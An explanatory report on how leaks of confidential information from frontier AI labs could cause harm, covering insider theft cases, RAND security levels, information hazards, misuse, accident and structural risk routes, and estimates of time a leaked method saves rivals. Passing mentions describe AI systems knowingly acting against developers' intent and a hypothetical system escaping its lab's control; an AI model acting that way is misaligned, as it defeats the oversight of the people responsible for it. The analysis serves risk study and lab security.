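# How leaked information from AI labs could cause harm

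## What AI labs keep secret and how it gets out

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of its time. In 2026 the best-known ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their confidential information includes finished models, methods for building better ones, test results, and plans. A leak from any technology company can hurt its business, but a leak from a frontier lab could also harm people who have no stake in the company. Someone might use a stolen model to hurt others, a careless developer might build a system it cannot control, or competing labs might take fewer precautions once one of them loses its lead.

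Governments have begun to treat the theft of AI secrets as a national security issue. When federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, FBI director Kash Patel said protecting AI secrets was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

### What a lab has to hide

Labs build a model from computing power, data and algorithms. During training, a program works through an enormous body of text and other material, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to gradually improve its predictions. These numbers are called the model weights. The lab stores them in a file, and a thief who copied it could run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini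 Ultra, both of which newer models have long since overtaken. The thief would still need computers to run the model, and RAND then put the price of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the architecture, meaning the layout of the model before training, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better, or cheaper to build or run. It sorts these insights by the stage at which a lab applies them.

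The technical insights that labs keep secret today are presumably successors to published ones about training, post-training and inference. On training, researchers reported in 2022 that a lab with a fixed budget of computing power should often train a smaller model on more data than labs were then using. A lab that had known this earlier would have got better models for the same money. Post-training is what a lab does to a model after the long first round of training. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the ones they prefer, which makes it far better at following instructions. Inference means running the finished model. Labs can speed it up by having a small, fast model draft the next few words and the large model check them.

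Labs also have private knowledge of their own systems, such as how an unreleased model scored in testing and what it can do that no public model can. They have private plans and schedules too, such as the date of a release, the aim of the next training run or a deal under negotiation. Prosecutors accuse the OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026), conversations in that room covered research, coming products, commercial deals, dealings with government and progress that the company had not announced.

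Labs also keep secrets about their staff and security, such as who works on what, where they sit, and which systems protect the model weights. This information isn't about AI, but it may be what an intruder needs first. Prosecutors say the same engineer had searched an internal tool for building addresses, calendars and the whereabouts of executives.

### What counts as a leak

A leak occurs when an insider deliberately or carelessly passes confidential information to someone who is not authorised to have it. An insider is an employee, contractor or recent leaver who has, or had, legitimate access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set the same boundary. An employee may be authorised to read a document but not to give it to a rival.

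Information leaves labs in other ways too. Labs publish some of it themselves, including ideas they may have kept secret only a year earlier. Outside hackers steal some of it without an insider's help, although the distinction is less clear when they get in by tricking an employee into revealing a password. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of another lab's model to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. This may break the terms of service, but the rival uses only what the model shows its users and doesn't obtain any confidential documents.

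Whistleblowing is hard to classify because an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator may well pass on confidential information. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the recipient has a right to the information, which is partly a legal question. It would be odd to treat whistleblowers only as a security problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower reporting and protection as a security measure, alongside staff training and exit procedures. They do not say why, but presumably employees who can safely raise a concern inside the company have less reason to take it elsewhere.

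Whole models have leaked before. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta, in March 2023, and from the French company Mistral, in January 2024.

### Takers, talkers and leavers

The best-documented case of someone deliberately taking a lab's secrets is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and that he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number of files at more than 500, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors put it above 1,000 in their 2025 indictment. The files described Google's AI chips and the software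 that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding therefore took know-how about the machines on which Google trains its models, rather than a model itself, which makes this a borderline case of what RAND calls an algorithmic insight.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day short of twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has put sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret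 theft*. The partial acquittal is a reason not to assume that every theft from a lab is the work of a foreign state. Ding's conduct looks at least as much like starting a business as like spying. While still at Google, he had founded a company in China, and he circulated a document claiming that it needed only to copy Google's platform, upgrade it and build on it.

The OpenAI case is so far only an allegation. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, describes the accused as a former member of a product team. His lawyer calls the allegations out of character and points out that the charge is unlawful recording, not theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign power. OpenAI has found no indication that he improperly accessed weights or source code, and investigators have not established whether anyone received a recording. If prosecutors are right, he was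 a company insider who did not have permission to enter the room.

Some people leak information accidentally when they say too much at a conference, over dinner or to a friend. Sometimes the other person has steered them into it. Intelligence officers call this elicitation, a friendly conversation with questions chosen to get the target to volunteer more than they should. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to it because their field prizes open discussion and because they may not know which technical details are protected. OpenAI prepares its staff for such approaches. In one hypothetical training scenario, a spy keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child, makes small talk, and asks an employee about work. Mint describes similar warnings at Anthropic and Google.

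Employees can take secrets to a new job without copying a file or saying anything indiscreet, because what they have learned goes with them. Some may not realise that something they know is proprietary. Staff often move between AI companies, and these moves have led to lawsuits. OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and Elon Musk's xAI is suing a former engineer who, it alleges, stole secrets about its chatbot before joining a competitor. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports around 1,500 federal trade-secret cases across all industries in the United States in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

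The court cases mostly concern files, since files leave traces. Even Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the danger from former employees with the Ding indictment, a case of copying by a man who was still employed at the company. There is hardly any public record of leaks in which someone carries knowledge out only in their head. This is weak evidence of how common such leaks are, because the record would be sparse whether they were rare or routine.

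### Why a valuable insight can fit into one conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge an insight by six properties, including size, access, medium and observability. Size is how much information there is to convey. The best way to split a computing budget can be stated in a sentence, whereas a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work, and everyone who plans a training run needs to know how to split the budget. Medium is where the insight is stored, whether in code, slides, documents or memory. An insight is usually stored in several of these at once, so locking down a lab's code doesn't protect what its engineers remember. Observability is how much outsiders can infer about the insight from the product. A rival can guess something from a model's speed and benchmark scores, but a training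 trick may leave no visible sign.

Transferability and shelf life affect an insight's value to whoever obtains it more than they affect how it gets out. An insight transfers well if it works across different models and hardware, as the budget rule largely does. Its shelf life ends when the field moves on or somebody else discovers the same thing, which can take weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between the strategic value of an insight and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Workshop participants thought an idea like that could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowledge of failures is also valuable. If one engineer tells another that a promising method went nowhere after six months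 of work, the listener's employer could avoid repeating that work.

A few words can reveal a lot because the listener already has the background knowledge. The weights of a frontier model fill at least a terabyte, as much data as more than 300 million pages of text at about 3,000 characters a page. One page can be enough to convey an insight, but only to a reader who already knows how to train a large model and is stuck on the problem that the page solves.

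Weights are therefore easier to use than insights but harder to move. A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and most staff never need to read the whole file. RAND's standard for weights rules out copies on laptops as early as the second of its five levels, but no lab could apply that rule to ideas, because engineers need them to do their jobs. Insights are useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to act on them, so a small criminal group would probably get more out of stolen weights than out of a stolen training recipe, although it could sell the recipe to someone better equipped. A well-equipped rival may gain more from the recipe, because a good method improves every model it trains from then on, while weights give it only one model. A close look at the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

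### What RAND's experts found about human sources

For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels (SL). Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a lab's defences should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals after an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
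| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but better access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The strongest states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The classes are thresholds on a continuum. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because it judged that a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The standard for SL5 is weaker than for the lower levels, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations. A lab may also aim at different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. The top levels are expensive and limit staff's freedom to work.

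To extend the scale to insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. They also conducted eight longer interviews and searched the literature. Their study, published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at an insight. These include software flaws, stolen credentials, faulty access controls, surveillance, physical entry, compromised suppliers, weaknesses specific to AI systems, and human sources. Most of the vectors come from the earlier study of weights. Six are new, and two of those, former employees and elicitation, concern people.

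Experts judged, yes or no, whether each vector was feasible for each class of attacker. The researchers added up the answers and converted the totals to ratings from 1 to 5. They then compared the perceived strength of the attackers with that of the defences to find levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

Workshop participants consistently named human sources as the highest-priority threat. They worried a good deal about employees who accidentally disclose information, which no technical control can fully prevent. They also rated some of these routes, including former employees, as feasible even for an amateur with a thousand dollars, because such attacks rely on failures by the lab and require little skill from the attacker.

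Twenty people is a small panel, and its make-up limits how far its ratings can be relied on. RAND's breakdown lists four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human-intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel is therefore much better suited to judging how a secret might get out than what it would be worth. A score near 5 presumably means that nearly everyone answered yes, so it measures agreement that an attack could work, not how often anyone tries it.

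Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also state that they did not try to measure the effect of stealing any particular insight, and they take no position on which insights a lab should protect. Their study is decent support for the claim that people can easily carry insights out of a lab, but it provides no evidence about how much harm follows.

### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the wider idea in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false rumours. Bostrom set out only to catalogue these harms, so he did not judge how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of open information.

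Several entries in Bostrom's catalogue fit the secrets of AI labs fairly well. A data hazard comes from detailed specifications, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and model weights seem to belong here. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. A
 developer who is suitably prepared may need only the idea of using fission for a bomb, and most algorithmic insights are of this kind. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, which would apply to a leaked test result. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the potent item among many that are already public. A leaked plan could do that if it revealed to rivals which of a hundred published methods a leading lab had chosen to pursue. Bostrom also mentions that a firm can gain another's valuable information by hiring away its employees, and he warns that clumsy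 attempts at suppression can backfire because an adversary who notices them will infer that the secret is worth having.

The word's meaning has since changed. On LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, people shorten it to "infohazard" and use it for two rather different things. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* gives the examples of a formula for cold fusion in a garage, which would endanger everybody nearby, and an idea that causes people great mental harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected in July 2022 to using "infohazard" for collectively destructive information, and some forum members now say "exfohazard" for information that is dangerous in other people's hands.

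The objection is fair for the short form, but Bostrom's own definition always covered both harm to the person who learns the information and harm to others. Harm to others is what matters for lab leaks, because a training trick doesn't hurt the person who hears it. The one exception is what Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which having some piece of information makes its holder a target. Engineers who know a lab's secrets run that risk before anything has leaked.

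## Misuse, accident and structure as three routes to harm

Writers on AI risk often sort possible harms into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way its builders did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that people who use these two categories tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where they find a culprit or a faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means examining the incentives that lead people, including competent and well-meaning ones, to take that step.

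People worried about misuse would try to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those worried about accidents would try to make an engineer more careful or more skilled. Both approaches assume that the risk would fall a good deal if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations it would hardly change, presumably because somebody else would soon take the same step. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. By this reasoning, the causes of a risk are at least partly structural if changing one agent's behaviour would not remove most of the risk.

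Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before 1914. Timetables interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped push states into a general war even though they were mostly trying to defend themselves. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. They acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. The German historian Fritz Fischer held Germany responsible for starting the war, and if he was right, a different government in Berlin might have removed most of the danger. So the result of the test can depend on a historical claim that is hard to settle.

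Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

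Nine months after that article, the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reported that the agency also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers, as well as Arizona's oversight, and that its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain". An attentive driver might well have saved Herzberg. But Uber would still have been running cars without emergency braking and supervising their drivers badly, so another crash would have remained likely. The test therefore works better for a continuing risk than for a single event. Its result also depends on who counts as an agent. If Uber counts as one, more care by Uber would have removed most of this risk, though not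 the commercial pressure on other companies.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), has since turned the test into a definition of structural risks. These are harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The paper divides accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. It leaves structural risks out of its technical plan because dealing with them often takes new norms or institutions that a single developer can't create.

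Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that technology changes people's incentives, which in turn change how people build technology. A leak might shorten the time by which one lab leads its nearest rival, and so change the incentives of every lab in the race. Those incentives might then affect how carefully the labs build their next systems.

### One leaked method, three recipients

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab tells a friend over dinner about a new training method that cuts the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance to a third. The example is invented, but the size of the gain is realistic, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods produce a roughly threefold gain across the field each year.

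The indiscretion is plausible. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on lab security, describes gossip about confidential company information as a pastime in the AI tech scene. The indiscretion can have consequences only if the researcher said enough to be useful and the friend understood enough to repeat it. If the friend remembers only that the lab has found some way to train models cheaply, then only the method's existence has leaked.

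Suppose first that the friend works for a rival lab and describes the method to a colleague who plans training runs. The rival must have the chips, data and engineers to try it, and the method must work on the rival's own models. The rival must not have discovered it already, or be about to. It must also use the saving to build a more capable model rather than just spend less. If all this happens, the rival will catch up somewhat, but harm becomes more likely only if one or both labs respond to the closer race by taking less care, for example by shortening safety tests, and if the tests they skip would have caught something serious. Any resulting harm would come by the structural route, because nobody involved is malicious or incompetent and the outcome would probably be the same if a different rival had heard the secret.

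Now suppose the friend mentions the conversation to someone who reports to a foreign intelligence service. The service probably doesn't train large models itself, so it must pass the method to a laboratory at home that can. For this to lead to misuse, the government must also want to do harm with the resulting system, perhaps by attacking another country's power grid, and the system must make the attack easier than the government's existing models would. The service might instead be more interested in the researcher, who knows valuable things and talks about them, and it could use that knowledge to plan an attack on lab staff. The leak would then cause harm only if the service didn't already know about the researcher, its approach succeeds, and it gets something it can use to do damage.

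Finally, the secret could reach a developer that is ambitious and careless. If a system with dangerous abilities costs $900 million to train by the usual methods and $300 million by the new one, the leak matters only to developers with budgets in between, because those with less still can't afford the system and those with more could have built it already. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a similar "Goldilocks zone", in which people are capable enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. For the leak to cause harm by the accident route, the developer must then decide to build the system, leave out precautions that a better lab would have taken, and produce something that misbehaves so badly that nobody can contain the damage. If methods across the field keep improving threefold a year, the same system will cost about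 $300 million in a year anyway, so the leak only brings the danger forward. That could still matter if people would have used the year to learn how to make such systems safe.

### The four links

The same chain runs through all three stories:

1. Confidential information gets out.
2. It reaches someone who can use it.
3. It gives them something they would not soon have had anyway.
4. As a result, harm becomes more likely.

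The harm occurs only if every step in the chain does. If the friend forgets the conversation, the information goes no further. If the friend repeats it only to people who can't train a large model and don't pass it on, nobody can use it. A rival that had already found the same method gains nothing by hearing about it. A lab that uses the method to reduce its electricity bill, and tests its models as carefully as before, benefits without endangering anyone.

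Because all four links must hold, a leak can easily happen and still be unlikely to cause harm. If, for illustration, each link had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold in one case out of sixteen. The real odds will differ from one secret to another. But people can repeat a secret many times, so one leak may start many chains, and a break in one doesn't stop the others. Even if the rival already knew the method, the careless developer could still cause harm with it. A small chance of harm may also be worth worrying about if the harm would be very large.

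The two middle links come largely from Shevlane and Dafoe, who studied whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers benefit from the research only if they can understand and apply it, which may take a lot of money and further know-how. They benefit less if they could have discovered it themselves, or if other attackers would have shared it with them. Leaks differ from publications because anyone can read a published paper, including people working on defences, whereas a secret told over dinner is more likely to reach only attackers or only defenders.

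Shevlane and Dafoe also think that researchers deciding whether to publish should set aside the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The same reasoning seems to apply to employees. A particular leak may make little difference because the secret was about to come out anyway, but if every employee reasons like this, secrets will come out much sooner. The chance that others would have discovered the method therefore helps to estimate the damage from one leak, but it is a poor basis for a rule about how staff should behave.

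A leak can cause harm even if the rival already knows the method and learns nothing from it. The leading lab may find out about the leak, conclude that it has lost its lead, and cut its safety testing short. The harmful information is then the news of the leak, which passes through the same four links of the chain: it gets out, it reaches a lab that can act on it, the lab learns something new, and the lab becomes less careful.

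The last link is usually the hardest to establish. Some insights are clearly relevant to harm, such as a technique that makes it easier to develop a weapon of mass destruction. Most make AI systems better or cheaper in general. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether spreading such insights is good or bad for society on balance.

### Ladish and Heim's argument from compromised labs

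In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, then on the security team at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, wrote *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, an early and fairly complete version of the argument that poor security at AI labs endangers everyone. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They believe AGI could cause human extinction if its developers are not extremely cautious.

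They argue that companies and governments will compete hard to build AGI, and that some will try to gain an edge by breaking into the organisations that are ahead, or into their suppliers. Those organisations are hard to defend because they depend on enormous amounts of hardware and software, and because attackers can deceive their staff. A successful break-in makes it easier for incautious or uncooperative actors to develop AGI and increases the competitive pressure on everyone else. On this argument, better security should reduce the risk of extinction by limiting both effects. In this report's terms, easier access for incautious actors is the accident route and greater competitive pressure is the structural route.

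Ladish and Heim's evidence is strongest on break-ins. Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013 and stole designs. In 2020 hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others after manipulating a few employees into giving them access to internal tools. Hackers also broke into Nvidia, which designs the chips used to train most large AI models, probably using similar tricks. Ladish and Heim thought that teenagers might have been behind both the Twitter and Nvidia attacks. AI labs were not much better prepared at the time. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 had two people, both part-time.

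They offer much less evidence for the later links. They say that Nvidia's stolen designs could help less cautious companies make better AI chips, but don't show that this happened. They also don't explain in detail why theft would add to competitive pressure. Presumably a lab whose secrets keep leaking has a smaller lead and feels less able to slow down. But theft might also slow the race, because a lab that expected rivals to copy every advance would have less reason to spend billions on making one. Their argument concerns hackers more than talkative staff, but this doesn't matter much for the last three links, since a rival can use a method equally well whether it came from a stolen laptop or a dinner conversation.

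### Objections to the categories

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger asks people to stop dividing risks into accidents and misuse, at least without caveats. He is writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and thinks most of it is structural, like climate change. He argues that calling a disaster an accident suggests nobody could have foreseen it, when the developers may have seen an obvious danger and failed to take it seriously. The word "misuse" suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, which he thinks almost nobody does. He expects that fairly ordinary, somewhat selfish people will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey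 of 272 experts, similarly predicted that competition will push firms to release models even when they know that great harm is probable.

Part of this dispute is about words. Several people replied to Krueger that an accident can be somebody's fault. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" removes blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He also said that he objects less to the words "misuse" and "accident" than to the assumption that every case must be one or the other.

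That objection is sound, and it applies to leaks too. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, lists the grades of fault used in law, which cover the cases in between. Someone may intend a harm, know it will happen as a side effect, know it might happen, fail to foresee it when they should have, or have no way of foreseeing it. The researcher at dinner did not intend any harm but should have known that the secret might spread. In law that looks like negligence, or recklessness if the researcher did know.

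*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and argues that structure is best understood as a way of looking at a risk. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural, because one can examine the incentives behind any harm, even one that also involves malice or incompetence. This is a problem for Krueger's claim that most existential risk is structural, unless he means only that incentives are an important cause of most of it. In a comment below the post, the author adds that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes a compatible view and says that races between developers amplify other risks.

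### A stolen method and an accident

The categories fail when a case involves more than one of them. In one hypothetical case, a government fears falling behind in AI and orders a lab it supports to catch up. Its intelligence service steals a training method from a foreign company. The lab uses the method to train a much more powerful system, skips several months of testing to meet a deadline, and loses control of the system, which does serious damage abroad.

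Shah and colleagues use "misuse" only for cases where a user instructs an AI system to cause harm. Nobody did that here, so the disaster wasn't misuse, even though the theft was deliberate and hostile. Rob Bensinger, replying to Krueger, discussed a similar case in which someone tries to use AI to become dictator but can't make the system do what he wants. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the person's aims make no difference if he can't make the system serve them. By that reasoning the stolen method also led to an accident, although the lab was at least negligent and the government may have known the risk it was taking.

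The case may also be structural, depending on how other governments would have acted in the same position, which the story leaves out. If they would have tested the system properly, changing this government's behaviour would have removed most of the risk. If several governments were equally afraid of falling behind, stopping one of them would have achieved much less, since another might have stolen the same method and skipped the same tests.

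The categories are therefore more useful for choosing remedies than for classifying leaks or counting the cases in each. One of Krueger's critics suggested using them to choose remedies, and Shah and colleagues say that their own risk areas overlap and that they grouped harms by what might prevent them. In the case of the stolen method, the company could have guarded its secret better, the lab could have tested its system for longer, or the governments could have agreed on limits that made each of them less afraid of the others. Any one of these might have prevented the harm. Some measures help on more than one route. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds it plausible that many social factors, such as a less intense race, affect the risks of an AI takeover and of catastrophic misuse in the same direction.

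The categories also help identify what evidence is relevant to a claim that a leak is dangerous. A claim about misuse depends on who wants to do harm and what they still lack. A claim about accidents depends on whether a careless developer is close enough to building a dangerous system for the leaked secret to make the difference, and on how much safer the system would have been if another developer had built it. A structural claim depends on how labs behave when their lead shrinks.

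## How much time a leaked secret saves a rival lab

A leak from an AI lab shortens the lab's lead by saving a rival time. Nobody seems to have measured this saving directly, but a simple formula gives a rough estimate of several months for a very good method. A rival would probably gain less, because it might have found the method anyway or be unable to use it.

### From an efficiency gain to months

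Effective compute is the computing power a lab uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A lab that keeps the same chips but adopts a method three times as efficient triples its effective compute, as if it had three times as many chips.

A rival's effective compute grows even without a leak, because the rival buys chips and improves its own methods. If it grows by a factor g every year, it will have grown by g^t after t years. A leaked method multiplies it by some gain G at once. The time saved is however long the rival would otherwise have needed to grow by G, so it is the t for which g^t = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

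time saved in years = ln(G) / ln(g)

The method in the invented dinner conversation cuts the computing power needed to a third, so G is 3. If the rival's methods improve threefold a year and its stock of chips stays the same, g is also 3 and the leak saves one year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate the leak saves ln(3)/ln(6) = 0.61 years, or about seven months.

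Most frontier labs are also buying chips quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year. With methods improving threefold a year as well, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and at that rate the leak saves about five months. The table also includes a more ordinary trick that makes training 20 per cent more efficient.

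| Yearly growth of the rival's effective compute | Saved by a threefold gain | Saved by a 20 per cent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3x (methods only) | 12 months | 9 weeks |
| 6x (methods only, Epoch's estimate) | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| 15x (methods 3x, chips 5x) | 5 months | 4 weeks |
| 30x (methods 6x, chips 5x) | 4 months | 3 weeks |

The same secret therefore saves more time for a rival that can't get more chips. A company cut off by export controls might need a year to match a threefold gain through better methods alone, while a company with a fast-growing data centre would need less than half as long. This fits the observation by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that stolen methods can offset a disadvantage in hardware.

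They also write that theft of insights could compress years of AI progress. The formula suggests that this would take a very large theft. To save two years, a rival with a fixed stock of chips would need a ninefold gain, and one growing fifteenfold a year would need a 225-fold gain. A single method that achieved that would be remarkable. But small gains multiply. Ten separate tricks worth 20 per cent each give a sixfold gain if they all work together, which saves about eight months at the fifteenfold rate. An engineer who changes jobs may well know ten such tricks. Still, a rival can hardly gain two years from a lab whose methods are only six months ahead of its own.

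### Why estimates of progress differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. Their margin of error was wide, and the halving time could be anywhere from about five to fourteen months.

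Epoch's later estimate is twice as high and even less certain, with a range from 1x to 50x. Part of the difference probably comes from how each estimate defines performance. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text. A method that teaches a model to follow instructions, or to work through a hard problem before answering, may make it much more useful without making it much better at predicting text. Many of the gains since 2023 have come from such methods, and the older data end too early to include them.

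Better methods are also hard to separate from everything else that has changed. Labs have improved their training data, and researchers can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a better method. Some methods save a lot of computing power in a large training run and hardly any in a small one, so the measured rate depends on the size of the models compared. Labs rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

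The formula gives very different results across Epoch's range. At 1x, methods aren't improving at all, and a rival with a fixed stock of chips would never make up a threefold gain. At 50x, it would need little more than three months. The results vary much less once growth in computing power is included, because a rival that buys five times as many chips each year will catch up eventually even if its methods don't improve. A threefold gain then saves about eight months at the bottom of Epoch's range and a little over two at the top. That is still a wide range, but it rules out both a few days and several years for a gain of that size.

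If progress speeds up, perhaps because AI systems take over more of the research, a leaked method will save a rival lab fewer months. The leak won't necessarily matter less, since the field will make more progress in each of those months.

### What reduces the saving

The formula assumes that the rival puts the whole method to work immediately and would not have had it without the leak, but neither assumption is likely to be entirely true.

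If the rival would have found the method by itself in three months, the leak can save it at most three months, even if the formula gives a longer time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the value of insights with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They point out that anyone who had obtained its core techniques before researchers described them publicly could have improved every later generation of their models. Everyone else could do the same once the description came out in 2017, so the thief's advantage would have lasted mainly until then, apart from whatever it had already built with the head start.

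A shortage of chips, data or engineers can also keep the rival from using what it learns. Such shortages matter less for post-training methods, because many take few resources to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a small team could use them to improve a model that somebody else has trained and published.

A leaked method may help a rival less than it helped the first lab, because the rival's engineers may have already removed some of the same waste. A threefold gain at the first lab might then be only a twofold gain at the rival. At fifteenfold yearly growth, that cuts the time saved from five months to three. If the rival then spends a month testing the method on small models, it saves two months. If there was an even chance that it already had the method, the expected saving is one month. These numbers are illustrative, but none is extreme, and together they reduce the original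 saving by four fifths.

A theft would lose less of its value if the rival knew which problem it was stuck on, because it could ask a recruit or a spy about that problem and avoid acquiring secrets it already has. The formula also leaves out the time a rival saves by hearing about failed experiments, because a failed experiment doesn't improve efficiency.

### Learning from the fact that something works

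A rival may also learn a lot just from seeing a competitor succeed. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer the idea behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive position. But anyone could see that the model spent longer on hard questions and did better on them, and OpenAI said publicly that it trained the model with reinforcement learning. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on several tests, and published a description of how R1 was trained.

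A leak of OpenAI's method on the day of the preview could therefore have saved DeepSeek four months at most, and probably less, because training and testing would have taken some of that time anyway. A leak a year earlier might have saved much more. Some information did get out before the preview, when Reuters reported in July 2024, from an internal document and an unnamed source, that OpenAI was working on better reasoning under the code name Strawberry. The report revealed the direction of the research but not the method, and it is hard to tell whether any rival acted differently because of it.

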